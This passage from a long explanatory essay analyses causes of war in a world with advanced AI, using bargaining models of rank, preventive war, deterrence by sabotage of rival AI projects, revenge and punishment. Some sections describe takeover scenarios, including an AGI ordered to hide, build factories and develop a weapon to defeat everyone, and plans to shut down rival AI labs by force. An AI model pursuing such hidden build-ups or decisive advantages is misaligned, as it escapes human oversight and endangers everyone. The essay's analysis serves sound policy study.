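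The optimists' argument works best for a single ruler with no rivals. In a multipolar world, each owner of a superintelligence still has the other owners to fear, so abundance does not stop him from wanting power to keep himself safe. He might lose almost nothing by giving to the powerless, but a rival could use a gift to buy weapons.

It could still make war less attractive, because rich countries have more to lose. Suppose A and B grow so wealthy that a war would cost each as much as the whole disputed valley is worth, so that a and b rise from 0.1 to 1. With k at 0.5, A would then accept as little as 0.27 of the valley, and B would concede as much as 0.93. With k at 1, the range between the least A would accept and the most B would concede would still be zero, however rich they became.

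Abundance might also raise k. A tenth house adds little to anyone's comfort, but only one person can be first, however rich everyone becomes. People who already have everything they can use may care more about rank because they have little else left to want. The burning experiment offers slight support, since players with more money burned about as much as players with less. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2016) reports later experiments in which players whom the rules had arbitrarily favoured became about twice as aggressive when they could also steal. But the richest players in these experiments had only a few pounds more than the others, so they are a poor model of someone who owns a superintelligence.

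Whether people would still quarrel over their relative position depends largely on what the new wealth consists of. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a random sample of Swedes who cared a great deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and the safety of their cars compared. An AI that cured diseases and shortened the working week would therefore give most people something they could enjoy whatever their neighbours had. If it only multiplied incomes, people could still quarrel over who earned more.

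Rank is also less scarce than it looks, because people can compete on many scales. A singer loses no rank when someone else becomes a chess champion, and Renshon's local groups suggest that states, too, compare themselves with different rivals. Established powers can sometimes grant standing without giving up any land. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books on the subject, summarises Michelle Murray's argument that conflict spirals during shifts of power mainly because established powers refuse to recognise the claims of rising ones. If she is right, the two sides can bargain over recognition, though the established power may feel it is giving up its own place. It may also fear that a rival with more standing will find allies more easily and ask for more later.

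## Shifts in power and the incentive to strike first

A government that expects its rival to demand more later has a reason to fight now. A war fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called a *preventive war*. The government that starts one need not want glory or be mistaken about the facts. It might even be content with the present division of land if it expected that division to last.

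### A worked case

Suppose A and B dispute the revenue of a province, which is worth 1 in this period and in each of the next four. If they fight, the winner takes all the revenue from then on. A would win with probability 0.6 now, but B is growing, so from the next period that probability falls to 0.3. A war costs A 0.05 whenever it happens.

If A attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning five periods' revenue, so war is worth (0.6 × 5) − 0.05 = 2.95 to it. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most all of this period's revenue, which is 1. Later, B has to give A only enough to stop it from fighting, and a war will then be worth only (0.3 × 4) − 0.05 = 1.15 to A. Peace therefore gives A at most 1 + 1.15 = 2.15, so it attacks.

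If B also loses 0.05 by fighting, it can expect (0.4 × 5) − 0.05 = 1.95 from war. Both sides would prefer a peace that gave A 3 and B 2 over the five periods. But B can hand over only 1 now, so A would have to receive the other 2 later. By then, 1.15 would be enough to stop A from fighting, so B would gain by breaking its promise to hand over 2, even though it has good reason to make that promise now.

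A smaller shift in power leaves room for a deal:

| A's later chance of winning | War now | Most A can get now | What A gets later | Most A can get from peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.95 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.55 | 2.95 | 1 | 2.15 | 3.15 |

If A's chance falls only to 0.55, B can keep the peace by giving A between 0.8 and 0.9 of the present revenue. If it falls below 0.5, B cannot give A enough now to keep the peace.

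Making war more costly for A has a limited effect on its incentive to attack now, because it also weakens A's threat to fight later. If war costs A 0.5, attacking now is worth only 2.5, but B will give it only 0.7 later. Peace is then worth at most 1.7, so A still attacks. A holds back only if war would cost it more than 2, twice the revenue of a whole period. It would then rather take the present revenue and lose everything afterwards.

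This is Fearon's commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell (2006) as the standard account of how a shift in power can produce it.

In a *pre-emptive attack*, by contrast, the attacker strikes because it believes the other side is about to. Suppose that A and B dispute a single prize and neither is growing. A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does, and war leaves each side worse off by 0.05 of the prize's value. A will accept no less than 0.65 of the prize, which is what it could expect from striking first. B could expect 0.45 from striking first, so it will concede no more than 0.55. They therefore cannot agree on a division, and each has reason to fear that the other will move first. In the province example, B does not want to attack, only to be left alone while it grows.

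### When the rival is building AGI

AGI might produce an unusually large and lasting shift in power. Patell and Guest discuss the fear that the United States could use it to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let the country get its way by every means of power indefinitely. They are not sure that this is possible, since the leader would have to survive or prevent nuclear retaliation. Even if it isn't, rivals who believe that their survival as states is at stake may consider even a risk of nuclear war worth taking.

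The United States could promise restraint and stake its reputation on keeping the promise, but Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A loss of reputation that looks serious today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it had the advantage. Even a sincere promise might not last, because leaders change, and great power may change what they want. Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make the advantage hard or impossible to misuse, but the most effective of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

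They still think that reassurance could work, because a rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If A considers these three claims independent and each two-thirds likely, it puts the chance that all three are true at about 30 per cent. In the case of the province, A prefers peace as long as it thinks the fall to 0.3 is less than one-third likely, so it would hold back. But if B's growth would leave A with no chance of winning, A would attack at any estimate above about 17 per cent. Reassurance would then have to lower A's estimate from 30 per cent to below that level.

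Doubt about future power weakens the motive for preventive war, but doubt about present power can make war more likely by making it harder to find a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals could easily disagree about who would win. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

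### When many people have an AGI

Herd's 2024 scenario involves many owners of AGI. The first AGIs obey orders, but they do not improve fast enough to disable every rival project at once. Their owners would have to hack existing projects to sabotage them and then watch for new ones worldwide, and the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. The owners may also be too afraid to try. AGIs that can improve themselves therefore spread, until somebody tells one to hide, build its own factories and develop a weapon that will defeat everyone else. Herd thinks the first owner to abandon all restraint will probably win. He compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. He thinks a few governments might survive in such a world for a time, but not indefinitely.

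Herd cites a more systematic version of the argument, which sets out when striking before a rival's AGI exists is advantageous. Attack must be easier than defence, or a small advantage in intelligence must outweigh a large disadvantage in weapons and money. The means of attack must also be cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons make attack easier than defence, but they are neither cheap nor easy to hide, because they require scarce uranium and large, visible facilities. This has helped to limit them to about nine states. If anyone could make one from a sheet of metal, governments could hardly control them.

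According to this argument, AGI would probably meet these conditions, because a defender has to prepare for every method an attacker might choose. Even if defence were stronger in nine kinds of conflict out of ten, the attacker would choose the tenth. Each new generation of technology could also create another such weakness.

If striking first wins so easily, however, the owner of the first AGI should have been able to stop AGI from spreading. Its rivals had no AGI yet, so attacking them should have been easier than a later attack on rivals who have one. Herd answers that a strike can be possible but difficult and bloody, so a cautious owner might hold back where a ruthless one would not. Weapons may also improve in the meantime. The objection does not rule out his scenario, but the scenario requires that the first owner cannot or will not strike and that a later one can and will, even though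 its rivals have AGIs.

Technology may not favour attack so heavily. Russia could choose any method of attack against Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but it wanted to take the country, so much depends on the attacker's aims. One successful method of attack also does not necessarily win a war. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost.

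The threat of retaliation can deter an attack even when attacking is easy, as a reader notes in reply to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The post discusses plans for an AI company to shut down all its rivals by force. It argues that merely having such a plan is harmful, because it makes competitors race harder and fear for their safety. Governments that prepared to strike first would probably alarm each other in the same way, giving each other a reason to attack pre-emptively.

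Some critics hope that AIs would help prevent such conflicts, since every owner would have a superhuman adviser that could warn him of disaster. But in the case of the province, A attacks because it has calculated correctly, so a better adviser would also recommend attacking unless it could find a way to make B keep its promise. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which would address the cause of the war.

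### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AGI could try to disable it without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do this and propose a system based on it, called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

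According to one argument, a state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist, and a state that lost control of it would also put its rivals in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert operations to spoil the AI's training and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this response would not try to gain dominance.

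Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is possible because the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They would treat fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors, as one clear reason for sabotage.

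If A could always sabotage B's growth, its chance of winning the province would remain 0.6 and it would have no reason for a preventive war. If sabotage worked two times in three, A's average chance would be 0.5, and war and peace would be worth the same to it. If sabotage failed more than one time in three, A would still prefer war, even if sabotage had no other drawbacks.

Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would be such a reliable deterrent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could rebuild its data centres, spread the work over many sites or move it underground. They also doubt that governments would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would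 also find it harder to track their rivals' progress than the proposal assumes.

The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In his view the threat could encourage a race, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. He and two colleagues at the research institute RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the nuclear balance was more stable because neither side could gain by striking first,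 whereas this proposal requires both sides to be permanently ready to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading. Sabotage is meant to stop a project, so it can work even if the victim never learns who did it. Governments can also deter each other without setting exact limits. American generals have never said precisely how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and other states seem unwilling to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take longer than a few days to produce superintelligence, citing projections of months to years, which would leave time to act.

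Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that most of the dangers their critics describe come from the race itself. That is partly right, since A would have a reason to attack B whether or not anyone adopted a doctrine of deterrence. But their example of sabotage, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, is less reassuring than they suggest, because the two countries were at war in 2026 even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

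*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms would probably make even a successful system of sabotage threats temporary, and that it could work only if the important decision-makers already believed in it. Hendrycks and Khoja also see it as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments could end up threatening sabotage by default, even if nobody plans it. The practical question would then be whether they agree in advance on what would provoke an attack.

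### Sudden and gradual shifts

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks that many of its advantages will take years to have practical effects. The model of the province shows why speed matters. Suppose that A's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but in four equal steps. In the second period A's chance is 0.525, and a war is still worth (0.525 × 4) − 0.05 = 2.05 to it. B can therefore prevent an attack in the first period by giving A 0.9. By the same reasoning, the payments needed in the later periods are 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.25. None of these payments exceeds the revenue of its period, so B can afford them all. A becomes as weak as in the original case, but without a war.

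Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden shift in power. They argue that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. This is also why they disagree with Mazarr about data centres. Mazarr wants countries to hide, disperse and protect their AI systems so that nobody can gain by attacking them, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could regard such protection as a serious provocation. Protection makes everyone safer when power shifts slowly, but during a sudden shift it may leave a frightened rival with no way to stop the change except war.

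Nuclear weapons may limit how much a shift in power matters. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to one another's nuclear weapons. Nobody could properly test a plan to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear rival. If he is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from falling behind, and its losses in a preventive war against another nuclear power would far exceed the model's threshold of 2.

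Leaders would have to believe this, however. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, the fear of one could lead a state to attack. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also treats leaders' beliefs as important. The newsletter Import AI (2025) concludes from the RAND paper that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, since they could still learn the truth suddenly during a crisis.

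### The debate in late 2026

In late 2026, experts still disagreed about whether to expect preventive conflict over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues, who expect it, at one extreme and the RAND researchers who studied preventive attack at the other. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) give reasons on both sides. Many politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw clear signs that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers might fight over it anyway.

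CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. It nevertheless urges American officials to rehearse when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. The measures under discussion include espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Iran has already carried out such strikes, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls on the United States to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI. If the United States followed both recommendations, it would be preparing for possible attacks on Chinese AI while threatening to punish China for attacking American AI, and China would probably not see both policies as defensive.

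Other researchers look for ways to remove the incentive to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop work on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. In the province example, B might choose to grow more slowly if its growth could also ruin B.

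Each party to an agreement to slow down would still be tempted to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish cheats by more than they gained. But a cheat who had gained a decisive advantage would be too strong to punish. To address this, Manheim proposes that the agreement also include instructions for any future superintelligence on how to remedy the cheating. But an AI that simply obeyed the cheat would have no reason to follow the agreement.

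Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into racing. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Such talks could help each side learn what the other is building and what it would regard as an intolerable threat. Talks alone would not make promises enforceable, but the two sides would have to rely on promises less if they expected the shift in power to be smaller and slower.

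## Revenge and the wish to punish

The villagers' government wanted the officers to stand trial. Even if the patrol had gone home and nobody expected another massacre, many people would still want the officers to suffer. The view behind this wish is *retributivism*, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not their suffering prevents anything. Revenge is more personal, because the avenger wants to hurt those who hurt him or his own people. Revenge was a motive in only 11 of the 94 wars Lebow studied, but he asked only why wars began, and revenge may matter more for how far they escalate.

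### What revenge is for

*Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) argues that people evolved the desire for revenge because it deters others from harming them. Suppose B could gain 0.2 by raiding A, and A could retaliate in a way that made B lose 0.3 and A lose another 0.1. Retaliating wouldn't recover what A lost in the raid, so if the two will never meet again, an A that cares only about its own losses won't retaliate. B knows this and raids. But if A is willing to lose more than a third of a unit for each unit B loses, it will retaliate. If B knows that, it won't raid, and A may never have to take revenge.

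On this account, revenge teaches an aggressor to give more weight to the avenger's welfare, if only out of wariness. McCullough and his colleagues cite games in which one player divides a sum of money with another. When the second player has to accept any division, the first gives away about 28 per cent on average. When the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, offers average about 40 per cent. Onlookers matter too, since they may be the next aggressors. When two men argue in the street, the presence of a third person doubles the chance that they will come to blows, though not every study finds that an audience makes people more vengeful.

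People might also learn from experience that hitting back works, and the games cannot show whether the habit is learned or evolved. Either way, the desire for revenge would be a poor deterrent if it disappeared whenever revenge was pointless. McCullough and his colleagues give the example of people who behave aggressively towards a driver they will never meet again. Such encounters may have been rare for our ancestors, who lived in small groups and usually had to deal with an offender for years.

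A nuclear attack is a much worse case of the same problem. Once the missiles have landed, the threat of retaliation has failed to deter the attacker, and retaliating saves nobody. If leaders acted only on calculation, an attacker could expect the victim to do nothing. Rose McDermott and two colleagues, in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017), argue that nuclear threats are believable because everyone recognises the desire for revenge and expects others to act on it. If they are right, the same desire helps to prevent nuclear war and would make it far worse if it came. McDermott and her colleagues extend the argument from individuals to governments, whereas McCullough and his colleagues take no position on whether their theory applies to conflicts between groups.

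Revenge can also disappoint the person who takes it. McDermott and her colleagues report that the prospect of retaliation activates the brain's reward centres, but that in some studies most people felt worse after retaliating. A leader who expects a reprisal to bring his country peace of mind may therefore misjudge his own people as well as the enemy.

### One vengeful side is enough

In the bargaining model, p is A's chance of winning a war, and a and b are A's and B's losses from fighting. Suppose A values each unit of B's losses at r, and B values each unit of A's losses at s. War is then worth p − a + rb to A, so A will accept no smaller share in peace. War is worth 1 − p − b + sa to B, so B will concede up to p + b − sa. The bargaining range is therefore a + b − rb − sa wide.

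With p at 0.6, both costs at 0.1 and no desire for revenge on B's side, the limits are:

| r | A accepts at least | B concedes up to | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | None |

When r is 2.5, A wants 0.05 more than B will concede, although B has no wish to hurt A and both sides know the odds. If A cared about rank instead of revenge, and B cared about neither, there would always be a division both would accept. Enough land would satisfy A, because each field B gave up would also leave B further behind. In this model an avenger doesn't count B's lost fields as suffering, so more land satisfies A only by making A richer.

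An r of 2.5 is high. A would accept a loss of 2.5 to inflict a loss of 1, whereas the strangers in Zizzo and Oswald's burning experiment paid at most a quarter of the damage they did. Less hatred is enough if both sides feel it, since the range disappears when r and s are both 1. Less is also enough if A can hurt B without suffering much itself. If A loses only 0.01 from war, the range disappears once r exceeds 1.1. Technology that protects its owner while he attacks others could therefore turn a fairly ordinary grudge into a reason for war.

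More destructive weapons normally widen the range of settlements both sides would accept, but here they can narrow it. If war costs each side 1 instead of 0.1, and A's r is 2.5, A demands 2.1, which is more than twice the whole prize. That follows only if A keeps gaining from B's losses at the same rate, however large they get. If A gains nothing from B's losses beyond the first 0.1, war is worth 0.6 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.15 to A, and A would rather give up the prize than fight.

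Much depends on whether the wish to punish has a limit. McDermott and her colleagues distinguish two kinds of retaliation, which they call *negative reciprocity* and revenge. In negative reciprocity, an angry person hits back in rough proportion to the harm, wanting the offender to understand that he did wrong and to behave better. In revenge, a person who hates the offender wants him to suffer or disappear, and doesn't care what he understands. They cite an experiment on the Arab–Israeli conflict in which inducing anger made people more willing to compromise in negotiations, while inducing hatred made them less willing. Anger often turns into hatred when the offender refuses to change.

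### How feuds grow

A feud can escalate even when both sides want only to get even. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor started each round by pressing one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a letter. That person then pressed the partner's finger for three seconds, and the partner pressed back. Each person was told to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent on each turn. At that rate, eight turns would multiply the force by about 13, from 0.25 newtons to 3.3.

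A second experiment explained why. Twelve other people, each tested alone, felt a force on the left index finger and tried to reproduce it. They pressed too hard with the right index finger but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and his colleagues conclude that the brain predicts what the body's own movements will feel like and subtracts part of the sensation, so that people feel their own force about half as strongly as the same force from outside. When two children each say that the other hit harder, both may be accurately reporting what they felt.

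The joystick result makes the experiment a weaker guide to war than its title suggests, because a general who orders a missile strike is more like the person with the joystick, and he doesn't feel the blow at all. But nations have another reason to think their own blows are light, because they mourn their own dead more than the enemy's. Suppose each side counts one of its own dead as equal to two of the enemy's, and takes what it regards as exact revenge. If forty villagers are killed, the first reprisal kills eighty people, the second kills 160 and the eighth kills 10,240. If each reprisal were instead 38 per cent larger than the last, as in the finger experiment, the eighth would kill about 530.

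Neither side in this feud wants to do more than get even. It ends only if one side runs out of weapons or accepts less than it thinks it is owed. In the past, clans often ran out of men and money first, but people with powerful technology could continue for many more rounds.

### Blaming the wrong party

Revenge deters only if it falls on the offender. In the earlier example, B could gain 0.2 by a raid and would lose 0.3 if A hit back. Suppose A correctly blames and punishes B for 90 per cent of B's raids, but other groups raid A so often that A would also wrongly punish B 30 per cent of the time if B stayed at home. Raiding then raises B's chance of punishment by only 60 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.18. This is less than the 0.2 B gains, so B does better by raiding even though A is as vengeful as before. If A punishes B when B has stayed at home, B also has a grievance of its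 own.

Victims also have to judge intentions. As McCullough and his colleagues point out, an accident is no evidence of how much the offender cares about the victim's welfare, so revenge has nothing to correct. If the patrol crossed the border because of a faulty map, killing its officers would teach their government very little. But the villagers' relatives may find this explanation hard to believe, because the other government would give it even if it were false.

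McDermott and her colleagues worry most about attackers with no "return address", such as a terrorist group that disperses across borders after using a nuclear device. The victim still wants revenge, but such attackers don't fear it enough to hold back. The researchers think the desire for revenge will then fuel conflict, most likely against people who resemble the attackers or live near them.

A careful investigation would reduce such mistakes, but it takes time, and a government that delays can lose foreign support for retaliating. McDermott and her colleagues think Russia, France and Britain would probably have accepted an Austrian invasion of Serbia immediately after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Austria waited six weeks, and by then its attack looked like a calculated attempt to change the balance of power. A government that expects foreign sympathy to fade therefore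 has a reason to strike before it knows who is to blame.

### Vengeful voters and proud leaders

Leaders who don't want revenge may still depend on voters who do. In *War and Revenge* (2015), the political scientist Rachel Stein argues that some democracies start more conflicts than others because their voters' beliefs about revenge differ. All elected leaders have to consider public opinion, and those with vengeful voters can more easily win support for using force. Stein used whether a country kept the death penalty as a sign of such beliefs, and found that democracies that kept it were more likely to start disputes. This measure is indirect, because a country could keep both the death penalty and a large army for reasons that have little to do with revenge.

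In a survey for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war that Iran had started and that the United States would eventually win. Fighting on would kill 20,000 American soldiers, but bombing an Iranian city could end the war at once. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, a majority preferred the strike to fighting on if it would kill 100,000 civilians. If it would kill two million, almost half still preferred it, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had already ordered it.

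These answers may come from a wish to protect soldiers, a wish to punish Iran, or both. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tried to separate the two by surveying 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. They varied the number of soldiers who would die and scored each person from 0 to 8 for punitive attitudes. Some of the eight questions were about punishment, such as whether the state should execute murderers and whether some people deserve to suffer, and others were about abortion, guns and the border. People who scored five or more were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as people who scored 0 or 1. More than 40 per cent of these high scorers would have killed 100,000 civilians, or even two million, to save a hundred soldiers.

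The score partly measures politics, since two-thirds of Republicans but fewer than a tenth of Democrats were in the highest group. But party made little difference among people with similar scores. In the highest group, 47 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people.

Another result counts against revenge as the main motive. In one version of the story, Iran had attacked the United States just as before, but the article mentioned only political tension at home and gave no figure for the soldiers who would die. Even among the most punitive people, no more than 20 per cent then supported a strike. If they had simply wanted revenge, they would have had the same reason to strike in every version. Slovic and his colleagues conclude that protecting soldiers was the dominant reason. Most punitive people seem to need some justification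 beyond revenge before they support such terrible force, though a weak one may be enough.

Support for such strikes also depends on how people are asked about them. Researchers who repeated Sagan and Valentino's survey report, in an article reposted by Iran Daily, that support fell sharply when they slightly changed the format of the question, and especially when they prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of killing civilians. Leaders could therefore influence support for a strike by raising these ethical and legal questions or keeping them out of the debate.

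Leaders also have their own pride. Some communities expect a man to answer an insult with violence, and McCullough and his colleagues cite a study of about 900 adolescent boys in which those who accepted such a code committed more violence a year later. *Honor and War* (2016), by Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey, looked for a similar effect among American presidents by comparing those who grew up in the South, where ideas of honour are stronger, with the others. Disputes under southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve American force and lasted about twice as long, but they were also about three times as likely to end in an American victory. The number of presidents is small, and concern for a reputation is not the same as a desire for revenge. Still, the victories suggest that proud leaders survive in politics because their rivals sometimes give way.

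### Punishment without end

Some people may have a wish to punish that no amount of suffering would satisfy. To try to find out how common this is, David Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme beliefs. One statement, which participants rated from 1 to 7 for agreement, was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

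Many people agree with dramatic statements without thinking about them, so Althaus and his colleagues set a stricter test. They counted only people who agreed with the statement at 5 or above and also said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever. These people also had to choose "Forever" from a list that began with "Not at all" when asked how long the most evil people should feel such pain. On this measure, 11–14 per cent of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Similar statements about building "a system" for eternal pain produced similar or slightly lower figures.

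These percentages describe only the 1,084 people whom the researchers kept, about a third of the total. Participants had to pass two attention checks, report that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. The researchers also removed people who contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserves a very happy life and 60 per cent deserves eternal pain. They allowed such totals to reach 110 per cent, because some people are bad at arithmetic. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

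The strict test made a large difference to the results for Pakistan. Only 13 per cent of the original Pakistani sample remained after the researchers' exclusions. Of those participants, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent passed the whole test. Some who agreed may have wanted hell as a deterrent rather than a punishment. The samples came from online panels and do not represent whole countries, and the translations may have changed the meaning. Althaus and his colleagues suspect that people who rush through surveys for money read such a question as a request to express disapproval of evil people.

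The survey therefore can't show that one American in eight would build a hell, but it does make it hard to believe that almost nobody would want to. The usual objection is that people endorse things in surveys that they would never do, because acting takes effort and forces them to face what they are doing. Althaus and his colleagues answer that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as quick and abstract as answering a question. This answer applies mainly to someone who already has power over his enemies. In a multipolar world, someone who wanted to punish his enemies would first have to defeat them, and they would have strong reasons to resist.

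### What can take the place of revenge

Most angry people want something more limited, and a settlement can sometimes provide it. When r was 2.5, A wanted 0.75 of the prize and B would concede only 0.7. Suppose the deal also includes a trial of B's officers, and B loses 0.05 from the trial. A values that loss at 0.125, so it will now accept 0.625 of the prize, and B will concede up to 0.65. The trial makes a settlement possible again because A gains more from it than B loses.

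Compensation can do the same if A regards it as a penalty. Suppose B still hands over 0.7 in all, but now describes 0.02 of it as payment for the massacre. If A accepts that description, it enjoys B's loss of the 0.02 as well as its own gain, and the deal is worth 0.75 to it. But if A thinks B is trying to buy its silence, the payment achieves nothing.

An apology, by contrast, reduces the wish to punish. If it lowers r from 2.5 to 1.5, A will accept 0.65 without a trial. McDermott and her colleagues report that anger subsides when the offender acknowledges the wrong. They contrast Germany, which accepted more responsibility for its crimes in the Second World War and paid some reparations, with Japan, whose apparent lack of remorse still angers China and South Korea. They also credit South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission with turning hatred back into anger, which allows reconciliation.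 But apologizing is easy, and an offender who planned to strike again would do it too. McCullough and his colleagues think people forgive when they expect no further harm and value the relationship, so an apology should work best between countries that still have something to gain from each other.

The bombing of an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, which killed 270 people, eventually led to a settlement of this kind. Libya handed over two suspects in 1999, and Scottish judges tried them in the Netherlands. In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the victims' families, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The neutral location probably made the trial easier for Libya to accept. Such details can decide whether there is a deal. If B also lost 0.03 in standing from the trial in the model,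 and that loss gave A no satisfaction, B would concede only 0.62, and the range would close again. The officers' government in the valley feared such a loss.

Within a country, courts do more than satisfy the victim. A judge whom neither side has harmed sets the penalty, so it doesn't grow with each round of retaliation. The court hears evidence before it blames anyone, and the police can make both sides accept the verdict. Powerful states have no police above them, so a trial usually requires the consent of the accused officers' government. Even Libya, a weak country under sanctions, took more than ten years to agree.

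Replacing revenge also has a drawback, because the fear of revenge deters attacks. If B gains 0.2 by raiding A and then loses only 0.05 in a trial that settles the matter, it will raid again. To deter B, the settlement would have to punish B and also take back what it gained, and B would be much less willing to sign it.

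## Forcing others to follow one's norms

The religious movement in the valley wanted other people to obey its rules. A mild form of this wish is common and useful. Many people will give up money to punish someone who broke a rule, even if the offence didn't harm them. Researchers call this *third-party punishment*, and without it a society could enforce far fewer of its norms.

### How punishment sustains cooperation

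In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, each member of a four-person group received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters enlarged the pool and divided it equally among the four, including anyone who had contributed nothing. In one condition, players could also punish each other by paying one unit to take three from someone else. No two players met twice, so a punisher could not profit from an offender's later improvement. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, shows that contributions rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they could not.

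Suppose each unit in the pool pays 0.4 units to every member, as in a later version of the game. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute, he gets 20 + (0.4 × 60) = 44, which is 12 more than if he had contributed, and they get 24 each. But if each of the others then spends two units on punishing him, he loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

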